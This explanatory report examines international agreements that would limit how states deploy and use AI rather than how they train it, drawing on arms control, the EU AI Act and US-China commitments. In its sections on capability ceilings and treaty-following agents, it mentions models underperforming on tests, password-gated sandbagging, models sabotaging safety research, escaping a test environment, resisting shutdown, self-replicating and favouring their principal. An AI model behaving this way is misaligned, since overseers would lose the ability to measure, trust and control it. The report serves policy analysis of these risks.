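# International AI agreements that restrict deployment and use instead of training

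## What does it mean to restrict deployment and use instead of training?

An international agreement that restricts the deployment and use of artificial intelligence lets governments build powerful models but limits what they may do with them. A state could train and keep a model of any size. Depending on its wording, the agreement might bar the state from letting the model launch an attack without a human decision, or from putting the model into regular service once its measured abilities passed an agreed level.

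Most existing rules and proposals apply earlier, when a developer trains the model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, or individual arithmetic steps). A United States executive order, no longer in force, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither threshold imposes any duty on running the finished model. Drafts of international agreements also tend to focus on training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) observes that they largely rely on controlling the hardware developers need to build the most advanced systems.

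### One model, from research to use

To build a new general-purpose model, a company or ministry first does the research, chooses a design, and collects and cleans the data. It then pre-trains the model on billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Pre-training and post-training together make up training, the computation that produces the model's weights. Negotiators who want to stop a model at this stage can cap the computing power used for training or require the developer to get permission before starting.

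A model's weights are numbers that record the strength of the connections in its network, and when training ends the developer holds them as a file. Running the model to produce outputs is called inference. Making the file is far harder than running it. Developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the chips that trained it can then run copies of it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that these copies could number in the millions. If each task needs a hundred times more computation, however, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. A prohibition that applied once training ends would make it illegal to keep the file at all.

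Next the developer tests the model. A treaty could require a satisfactory result before the developer goes further. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a rule, under which states would allow wide deployment of a powerful model only after evaluating its risks to international security and judging them manageable. But performance in tests does not reliably predict performance in the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment, so tests could miss a dangerous ability.

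Developers usually use a model inside the company before giving outsiders access. This is called internal deployment, and it can last months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced cyberattack abilities. An early version was available inside the company from 24 February 2026. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, it released it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Some models may never be released to the public, and Delaney and colleagues think companies could become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since doing so would help competitors.

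A rule about public release alone would therefore not cover weeks or months of a model's regular service, and in some cases would cover none of it. Drafters can avoid this by defining "deploy" more broadly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that most of the definitions it examined can be read to cover more than public or commercial release. Here, deployment means putting a trained model into regular service for anyone, including the developer itself or a government.

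A developer can deploy a model to outsiders through a website or programming interface, where customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines. It can also publish the weights, but then it cannot recall them. The same weights can handle customer complaints in one office and search for software vulnerabilities in another, so a treaty can also forbid particular uses without restricting the model itself.

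In real projects, training and deployment overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own towards complex goals, blur the boundaries between development, testing and operation. Inference also happens during training. Ord describes how a laboratory can run an existing model at length to write high-quality material for training the next one. If a treaty restricts deployment but not training, whether this counts as use determines whether the treaty covers a large part of a laboratory's daily work.

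### Bans on possession, stationing and use

Arms control has always involved choosing which stage of a weapon's development or use to restrict. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, uses the term "arms control" for agreements over the research, development, production, fielding or employment of weapons.

A possession ban, such as the treaty against anti-personnel land mines, forbids having a weapon at all, and usually making it too. A member state of that treaty may understand the technology, but its army may not stockpile mines for war.

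A stationing ban forbids placing a weapon in a given region or environment but lets the owner keep it elsewhere. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) credits arms control agreements with keeping weapons of mass destruction out of space, and weapons off the Moon and out of Antarctica. Under the space ban, for example, a nuclear-armed state may store a warhead at home but may not put one in orbit.

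A use ban forbids using a weapon for a given purpose but leaves possession legal. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed using poison gas in war but not possessing it, as New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* notes.

An inspector needs different evidence for each kind of restriction. If a treaty bans possession of mines, a stock in a depot proves a breach. If it restricts where warheads are deployed, the inspector has to establish where a warhead is. If it bans only the use of gas shells, the inspector needs evidence that somebody used them. Evidence of a gas attack is usually gruesome and hard to hide, but an AI model can do forbidden work inside a data centre that looks unchanged from outside.

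### The vocabulary of verification

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as the processes and tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Secure World Foundation (2024) reviewed disarmament, arms-control and environmental agreements and found that several had no verification process. The rest relied on some mix of national reports, on-site inspections and remote observation.

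Diplomats call a state's own satellites and other remote intelligence its "national technical means". The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* explains that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty used the phrase as a euphemism for reconnaissance satellites. The United States and Russia have collected most of their information about each other's compliance by these means. Since the 1980s their treaties have added data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011).

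Remote observation of AI is fairly limited. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Satellite images also show little about how a large data centre is used. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

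A covert model is one that a state trains or holds without the knowledge of the other parties. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks for inspectors, who must confirm that the declared uses of large computing facilities are what the operator claims, and then that there are no undeclared uses. A covert model could come from undeclared work in a hidden data centre, or in a known one whose hours the operator has not fully accounted for. Merely holding such a model breaks a ban on possession, but it doesn't break a ban on use unless the parties have also promised to declare what they hold.

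Timing matters as much as detection. The United States has regarded a treaty as effectively verifiable, the Congressional Research Service explains, when it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Two terms follow from this standard:

- Breakout time is the time a party needs to go from a permitted state to a forbidden one.
- Timely detection is discovery of a violation early enough for the others to respond before the violator secures its advantage.

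Under a cap on training, a state that starts from nothing needs at least weeks or months to train a model, which gives its rivals time to respond. Daley observes that if rivals discover the training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they learn what happened but get no advance warning.

### Why move the prohibition towards use?

One political reason is that governments that regard AI as a contest are unlikely to stop building it, but may still agree not to use it in certain ways. Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military applications of AI is probably infeasible, but they see room for arms control in specific cases. President Trump was reluctant in September 2026 to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But two months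 later, his Treasury secretary said Trump and President Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Even people who want to stop AI development can see limits on use as a first step. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has a much more ambitious aim, but it sketches a hypothetical sequence that begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration against certain uses. The declaration includes a promise not to be first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The paper does not recommend this sequence. States may also accept limits on use readily because they give up little by doing so, in which case their readiness to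 agree is not evidence of restraint.

A more technical reason is that training compute, the amount of computation spent on training, is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a cap on it would not pause AI development even if the parties set it below today's usual levels, because better data and better algorithms would go on improving the models that fit under it. Extra inference can do the same without any new training run. A developer can let a model reason for longer, or sample many answers and keep the best. Ord offers a rule of thumb for the exchange rate, counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

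effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a model is trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the old American threshold, and its operator spends 10,000 times the usual computation on each task. Those four extra orders of magnitude of inference count as 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training, so the model might perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, well above the threshold. Ord notes that in early 2025 many techniques reached a point where more inference brought no further gains, though developers were quickly raising that point, and that the gains are largest where a solution is easy to check, as in mathematics and programming.

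The weakness of training compute as a proxy undermines fixed training thresholds and is a reason to restrict use, but it doesn't show that anyone could enforce such restrictions. Compute became the usual target for regulation for practical reasons that still hold. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that advanced AI needs a great deal of compute, and that chips are physical things that outsiders can detect, count and withhold, with about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones coming from a single manufacturer. Daley agrees that training compute is no permanent proxy but still defends it for the near term, because a large run leaves evidence before the model is complete. Inference leaves much less evidence. Scher and Thiergart call monitoring it difficult, since the monitors would have to know about every running copy. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing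 AI at the inference stage and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

The remaining reason for restricting use is that, with few exceptions, the harm that worries governments happens when a model acts or when a person acts with its help. A rule aimed at those actions leaves medicine, science and ordinary commerce alone. Ord writes that compute thresholds regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", though he adds that a threshold based on how people use a model would be harder to write. Delaney and colleagues list harms that internal models could cause before any release, including sabotage of a company's own safety research and help with a large cyberattack. They also worry about theft of the weights, after which none of the developer's safeguards apply. A ban on harmful use has to apply inside the laboratory to cover these cases.

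The main objection to restricting deployment and use instead of training is that whoever holds a model's weights can copy them and quickly start running them on chips that were doing lawful work an hour earlier. A legal stockpile of unused models may therefore make a forbidden deployment possible at short notice.

Whether a government would build and hide that stockpile depends on what it expects to gain from a model it has promised not to use. Can a ban on use discourage secret development, or only restrain what a state does with the model?

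## What exactly could such an agreement prohibit?

An agreement's drafters have four main options: name forbidden uses, cap the capabilities of deployed models, keep models out of listed military systems, or require approval before deployment. Whether a ban on use can discourage secret development depends first on which act it forbids. A government can prepare for years without violating a ban on something that happens only in wartime. If the ban instead covers a routine step, such as connecting a model to a missile battery, the violation happens earlier and the other parties have something to look for.

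### Naming the forbidden uses

The most direct design lists acts that no machine may perform on its own. A specimen clause, invented for illustration, could read:

> No Party shall allow an AI system to launch a nuclear weapon or begin a major attack unless an authorised person has decided on that launch or attack.

A party breaches such an agreement only when it launches a weapon or starts an attack without a human decision. It may still train a model to plan nuclear strikes, improve it, store it, and run it every day for logistics or intelligence.

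Drafters may prefer to ban giving AI systems authority over weapons, because a ban on use alone is broken only when it is too late to prevent the harm. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil-society campaign, gives the example of prohibiting "the delegation of nuclear launch authority" to AI systems. Under that wording, a government would break the treaty as soon as it issued a standing order delegating that authority, even if no missile were ever launched. The drawback is that the evidence would be a document or a software setting in one of the most closely guarded parts of the state.

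Suppose a defence laboratory puts a model in charge of a simulated missile force, and the model fires without human approval. No real weapon moves, so the laboratory has not breached the specimen clause. Most drafters would want to permit this, because a state needs such simulations to test whether a model stays within its limits. But the laboratory can also repeat the simulation many times and use the results to train a model that fights better on its own.

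The army then tests the model in an exercise. Officers connect it to real launchers loaded with dummy warheads, and for three days it chooses targets and gives the orders to fire. The specimen clause allows this too, because nobody has launched a nuclear weapon or attacked anyone. It is arguable whether a ban on delegation would prohibit the exercise. The army would say that it delegated authority only over dummies, and a rival would reply that soldiers need only replace the dummies with real warheads. The parties could avoid this dispute by prohibiting such exercises or requiring notice of them.

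Finally, a commander might use the model as an adviser. It ranks the targets and recommends a time, and she gives the order. This satisfies the clause, which requires only that an authorised person decide. She would also satisfy it if she had forty seconds, saw a single option, and all her information about the supposed incoming attack came from the model. To exclude that case, drafters would have to specify the conditions for a decision, such as evidence from outside the model, time to examine it, and freedom to refuse. An inspector would find any of these much harder to establish afterwards than the existence of a signed order.

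"Human involvement" is looser still. In a campaign against 300 air-defence sites, an officer could approve each target separately or approve the whole list at once. She could approve a category, such as any radar that switches on inside a marked area during the next three days, and leave the model to find the radars. Or she could approve only the aim of disabling the enemy's air defences and let the model pick the targets, weapons and times. A human is involved in every version. Even the loosest would seem to satisfy the reported Trump–Xi understanding, which covers only the start of a major operation, not the strikes a model orders afterwards.

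For weapons that kill people, the Red Lines campaign suggests a stricter standard of "meaningful human control and clear human accountability". That helps only if the parties define "meaningful". They could limit each approval to a maximum number of targets, a bounded area and an expiry time. Armed forces that expect to fight at machine speed would resist low limits, so negotiators would probably spend most of their time on these. They would also have to define a "major" attack and decide whether the term covers a cyberattack that blacks out a city but kills nobody directly.

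### Capping the ability of models in service

A capability ceiling spares negotiators the work of listing every dangerous use in advance:

> No Party shall keep in service an AI system that scores above the level in Annex A on the agreed tests.

A party may still train, study and store a more capable model, but it breaches the agreement if it deploys that model, even internally. Capability is the hardest term to define, because a test shows only what a system did under the test's conditions.

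A model can score low because it is weak or because the test is poor. An examiner who writes poor instructions, allows only one attempt at each task or leaves out a whole class of tasks will record less than the model can do. In a commercial market, developers have good reason to avoid this, since high scores attract customers. A ceiling on scores reverses the incentive, because developers then want the model to look just weak enough to stay under it and have no reason to search for abilities that the examiner missed.

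Models that recognise a test can underperform on it even when the examiner is thorough. A dishonest developer could create a similar effect on purpose, for example by training a model to fail at dangerous tasks unless the request contains a password.

Even an accurate score can go out of date without any change to the model's weights. An AI agent is a model plus its tools and scaffolding, the software that lets the model plan and act. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, notes that evaluators have trouble telling how much of an agent's performance depends on these additions. An operator could pass the test with the bare model, then give it a library of known software flaws and a team of copies of itself to work with.

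Extra inference can also raise a model's performance above the level that was tested. By Ord's rule of thumb, an operator who uses 100 times the tested amount of compute on each task might get the performance of a model trained with about 25 times as much compute, while still holding the original certificate.

Drafters could apply the ceiling to the whole system, including its tools and inference budget, and require a new test whenever the operator changes any part, but this would mean constant retesting. They could also set the limit well below the level they fear, but that would ban many useful systems. A test rigorous enough to convince a rival might also require the rival's experts to examine the model closely. *Treaty-Following AI* describes this as a trade-off between transparency and security, and says that it has undercut past arms-control agreements.

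Honest testing by a model's owner could probably show that the model is far above a ceiling, but a ceiling works poorly against an owner who wants the model to pass.

### Keeping models away from listed systems

Instead of measuring the model, a treaty could control what it is attached to:

> No Party shall connect an AI model to a military system listed in Annex B.

Annex B might list nuclear launch controls, early-warning networks and the command links of long-range missile forces. Connecting an AI model to any of these systems would breach the agreement, even if nobody used the connection. The rule resembles a ban on stationing weapons in a particular place, which prohibits their presence whether or not anyone uses them. A party could still use any model, however capable, for other work, including work in the same ministry.

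Under this wording, the officers in the military exercise break the rule when they attach the model to real launchers, even though the warheads are dummies. The laboratory's simulation remains legal. The commander's adviser is harder to classify because it depends on how its recommendations get from her screen to the missiles.

The word "connect" is difficult to define. A cable or a software interface plainly counts, but a model could also write its results to a database that the launch network reads an hour later, or produce a target list that a clerk types in by hand. If the clause covers every path from a model to a listed system, it forbids the clerk's work and perhaps the use of an AI weather forecast. If it covers only direct electronic links, a state can evade it by having someone type in the model's output. A compromise would forbid any path on which no person examines the output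 before it takes effect, but the parties would then have to agree on what counts as a proper examination, which raises the problem of human involvement again.

The agreement would also need to distinguish AI models from older automation. Missile-defence software already sorts radar tracks and can recommend responses using fixed rules, and no military would disconnect it because a poorly worded ban happened to cover it.

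### Requiring permission first

The fourth design puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to deploy:

> No Party shall put a covered model into service until the Joint Council has confirmed that the model passed the tests in Annex C, or has accepted a safety case for the proposed use.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose in a stated setting. Under an agreement that requires one, development stays legal, as does the testing that produces the evidence. A party breaches the agreement if it deploys a model without approval or outside the approved conditions. If a model has no valid approval, the other parties only have to show that it is in service, not that it is dangerous. Such an agreement can also allow a very capable model with strong safeguards, which a capability ceiling would prohibit.

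The hardest thing to define is when an approved model becomes a new one, since the developer may retrain it slightly, add a tool or allow it ten times as much inference. Requiring approval for every change would stop ordinary maintenance, but requiring it only for large changes would let a developer avoid review by making many small ones. Deciding who should approve models is just as hard. Rivals on the council could block a useful system for commercial or military advantage, while a state that approved its own models would give the others little reassurance.

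Rules of this kind also tend to spread back into development. For example, developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI may proceed with "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). A treaty meant to leave development unrestricted would have to specify exactly when the duty to seek approval begins.

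### What drafters can take from European law

The EU AI Act already contains prohibitions that don't restrict development. Article 5 bans "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of certain AI systems. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes this wording from the first of the article's original eight prohibitions. None of the three terms covers training a system or keeping it. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the targets as manipulative, exploitative, and social control or surveillance practices. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

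In July 2026 legislators made the separation explicit. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. Its preamble explains that the prohibition should not prevent companies from developing the technical ability to generate or manipulate images. The operative text then sets one test for suppliers and another for users:

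- A supplier breaks the law if the system is intended to produce the forbidden material. It also breaks the law if the system's design makes such output "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant modification, and the supplier has not installed reasonable and adequate safeguards.
- A user breaks the law only by using the system for the purpose of producing the material. Accidental output does not count.

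For child abuse material, the preamble also leaves room for legitimate red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system produce forbidden output to check whether it complies.

The supplier's test could improve the specimen clause on nuclear launch. A defence ministry would be in breach if it issued its forces a system whose design foreseeably and reproducibly led to an unauthorised launch, without an adequate safeguard against it. The other parties would not have to wait for an attack, and the laboratory could continue its simulations. The legality of the exercise would depend on whether the ministry had already put the system into service.

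The phrase "putting into service" is hard to interpret even in the EU, where the AI Act defines it as supplying a system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or "for own use in the Union". Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that this can include a developer's use of its own system, but he treats the Act's application to internal deployment as an open question. One difficulty is that the Act's scope provision covers providers that put AI systems into service, but mentions general-purpose models, the underlying components of many such systems, only when a provider places them on the market.

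The research exemptions add to the uncertainty. Pistillo reads the Act as excluding systems developed and deployed solely for scientific research and development, and arguably also research, testing and development before deployment. A company that used an unreleased model only to design its successor could try to claim that this was scientific research. California's Senate Bill 53 is clearer, because it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models. A treaty should also name internal use, and define when an experiment that runs every day counts as a service.

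For arms control, the Act's largest gap is its military exclusion. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems where they are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever carries out the activity. Treaty drafters could borrow the Act's terms for these activities, but the Act exempts most of what they would want to regulate. The exemption's boundary is also hard to draw, because, as Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* notes, national security is difficult to distinguish from public security. A treaty limited to military uses would have the same problem, since a model used to monitor a border for the police can also be used to find targets for artillery.

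There is little evidence yet of how well Article 5 works. About a year after the original bans took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them, and that the power to enforce them was split among many bodies. The Act shows that legislators can write a fairly precise ban on use, but it shows much less about whether such a ban changes behaviour, especially between states with no common regulator.

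### The lines campaigners propose

The Global Call for AI Red Lines began on 22 September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's session. More than 200 prominent people had signed it, including ten Nobel laureates, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). The call asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026.

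The Global Call for AI Red Lines distinguishes limits on how people use AI from limits on AI behaviours, meaning what AI systems can do. Its examples of forbidden uses include nuclear command, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, social scoring and systems that deceive people into thinking they are talking to a human. Its examples of forbidden behaviours include helping to develop weapons of mass destruction and replicating without explicit human authorisation.

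Some of these examples would restrict more than deployment. The campaign's line on weapons of mass destruction forbids only deploying a system that helps to develop them, but its lines on self-replication and on systems that nobody can immediately shut down after losing control of them also forbid development. The wider wording makes sense because a system that copies itself or resists being switched off could do damage during a laboratory test, before anyone had decided to deploy it. A rule that applies only from deployment would come too late to prevent such damage, however "service" is defined.

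The persuasion example combines two of the four designs, a ceiling and a use ban. It would prohibit deploying systems that are demonstrably more persuasive than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations. This is narrower than either design alone, so it restricts less legitimate activity, but an inspector would have to prove both the ability and the manipulation.

The campaign endorses none of these lines and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. It wants any treaty to have a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent oversight body. The organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up in every workshop they held, including offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons and loss of control. This is some evidence of agreement on the subjects a treaty should cover, at least among people willing to attend such workshops,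 but weak evidence that governments would accept any one definition of meaningful human control.

### Building the prohibition into the agent

All of these clauses require a government to ensure that its AI systems comply. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states design their AI agents to follow instructions but refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. An agent that obeyed its government without regard for the law would make cheating easier, because it would be less likely than an official to leak the violation, refuse an unethical order or be deterred by the threat of prosecution. It might even violate the treaty unprompted if it judged that its government would benefit. Other states could not easily tell whether somebody had ordered the violation, and might assume that somebody had.

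The paper outlines one way to build such an agent with current reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Suppose an officer tells the agent to disable an enemy's radars by dawn, and the treaty contains the specimen clause on major attacks. Before acting, the agent would:

1. Check whether the order, or any step in its plan, might conflict with the treaty.
2. Find the relevant clause and work through its plausible meanings, such as whether the operation is a "major attack".
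3. If the text is unclear, consult other applicable law or the rulings of the treaty's own tribunal.
4. Estimate how likely the action is to be a breach, and compare this with the level of legal risk that the parties have agreed to accept.
5. Refuse if the risk is too high, and otherwise continue.

There is some evidence that models can handle the legal reasoning. In 2025 researchers anonymously submitted AI-written arguments to the Jessup competition, a leading international law contest for students. Judges gave them average to superior scores, praising the organisation and clarity but finding the substantive analysis deficient. In experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, models correctly described how to identify customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from state practice. But when the researchers pressed the models on how they had reached their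 answers, they found that the models had not followed that method and had drawn on unsuitable sources such as reports by non-profit groups.

Moot-court scores are also weak evidence that an agent can do this job, because advocates win by making the best case for their side, while a treaty-following agent must sometimes find against its own government. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that models tend to tell users what they want to hear, so an agent might adopt a strained reading of the treaty that favours its principal, while the other side's agent adopts the opposite one. The paper suggests that the parties could stress-test the agents until both sides accept their interpretations, even if nobody can confirm how the agents reach them. This seems reasonable for familiar situations but less reliable for a crisis that the testers did not imagine. The evaluation problems that weaken a capability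 ceiling also apply here.

A more basic objection is that a state must still prove which agents it runs. The parties could publish the treaty text and the hidden instructions they give their agents, but the paper concedes that they would then have to verify that both sides' agents use these inputs and continue to use them. A government could also give a forbidden task to agents in a department the scheme doesn't cover. The parties could extend the rule to every agent a state deploys, or to every agent operating from its territory, but they would then have far more machines to account for.

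A government could show inspectors an obedient agent and keep an unrestricted copy elsewhere. The proposal would therefore be most useful to a government that intends to comply but worries that its own agents might not. It would do much less to stop a government that has decided to cheat.

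## What have governments agreed so far?

No government has accepted an international limit on the models it may train for its armed forces. Existing commitments on military AI concern use, and most are promises that a person will take part in certain decisions. They are far looser than a treaty could be. Some are only one sentence in a government's account of a summit, and the public knows the most recent one mainly from a television interview.

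### Human control over nuclear weapons

The oldest and narrowest promise is to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States declared in its Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, that all critical decisions about using nuclear weapons must involve a human. It also agreed with Britain and France that year to keep human control over nuclear launches, according to The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024).

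The United States followed with a broader initiative in February 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise to keep military AI within international humanitarian law (the law on conduct in war), to have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications, and to test systems for well-defined uses. They should also be able to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version included a provision for human involvement in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed from November 2023 left this out. More than fifty states had joined by the end of 2024, without China or Russia. The declaration has no legal force and no inspectors, so each state judges its own compliance. It is unclear how much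 weight the Trump administration gives it.

China made its first comparable promise in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). The agreement covers the decision itself but not any AI advice that informs it.

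The two governments did not define "human control", turn the promise into a treaty, or set up a way to check compliance. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) urged Trump and Xi to extend the promise to other nuclear powers and have their officials work out how to implement and verify it, which suggests that nobody had done so a year later. In February 2026, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the promise an important point of convergence. She also saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The promise does not forbid that integration.

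The commitment also required almost nothing new of the United States, which was already bound by its own policy. Four months before the Biden–Xi meeting, The Diplomat argued that this made the idea unattractive to Beijing, which might seem to be giving in to a demand that the Americans could make without giving anything up.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The next agreement came when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. The White House, which now calls AI "super intelligence" or SI, announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" in a fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times article *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's State Council published almost the same sentences a day later, quoted in the ChinaTechNews.com article *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation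 On AI* (2026).

The American and Chinese texts have such similar wording that it suggests officials negotiated it, which makes these commitments the best documented of 2026. But the White House reported that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text referred to AI throughout. The next exchange was to take place "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese text.

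The channel could help if, for example, an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory escaped its test environment and began probing an American power company's network. American officials would see an intrusion from China and have to guess whether Beijing had ordered it. A prompt message that the agent was out of control, with details of how to block it, might prevent a retaliatory attack. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted either side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). But the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, and it is unclear how serious an incident must be to warrant one.

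Experience with hotlines is discouraging. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials did not answer American calls over the "spy balloon" in February 2023. She explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. A fast-moving cyber incident could be over by then. A new channel will work better only if Beijing authorises someone to answer before the leadership has met.

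Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that rivals take to become more transparent and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She does not count them as arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI development and have no enforcement or verification. That seems right, since the governments can easily keep a promise to talk without changing how their armies use AI.

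It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. The Korea Times interpreted the announcement as referring to the Trump–Xi meeting planned for that month in Shenzhen. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods would be useful groundwork for a later agreement on deployment, but neither government appears to have published results from such an exchange.

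### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The two presidents met on 19 November 2026, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day, Bessent said on CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

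These promises differ widely in how much they restrict. A rule that humans must take part in any military decision covers a single drone's choice of target and perhaps the routing of a supply convoy. A rule that AI may not act autonomously in major actions lets armies leave small engagements to machines. A rule that requires a human only for the launch lets software run everything that follows.

The Chinese account is different again. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It does not mention military action, and it presents human control as something Xi urged, not something the two men agreed. Beijing had used nearly the same words in September, when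 its account of the Washington summit affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", so someone reading only the Chinese accounts would not know that anything new had happened in Shenzhen.

Bessent may still be right. Leaders often say more in private than their governments publish, and Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". But it will be hard to hold China to a promise that only American officials have described. The American broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how it would work. The leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be a natural occasion to put something in writing.

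The understanding is probably political rather than legally binding. Under international law, states can bind themselves orally, but only if they intend to, and nothing in either account suggests such an intention.

The lack of definitions may matter more to a commander than the legal status does. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Unless governments specify which decisions humans must make, he expects commanders under wartime pressure to come to rely on AI recommendations. Liao also thinks experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, negotiators can hardly tell which decisions to reserve for humans.

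### Proposals for a more exact promise

Shortly before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai had offered governments more precise language in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which sets out an American and a Chinese view. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, which helps inform official talks.

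Sisson proposes that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems, or on its strategically important infrastructure. She chose these targets because of how the victim might react. A government that loses contact with its missile forces may believe a nuclear strike is coming and have only minutes to respond. If an AI system caused the failure, it might have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or fallen under someone else's control, and the victim would struggle to distinguish any of these from an attack the other government had ordered.

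Jiang proposes explicit red lines against AI that independently decides to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacks nuclear command systems. He also proposes protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. The hotline is meant for incidents in which automated defences respond to each other. One country's system might block an apparent intrusion and strike back at its source, and the other country might read this as an unprovoked attack. The countries could use the hotline to establish that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

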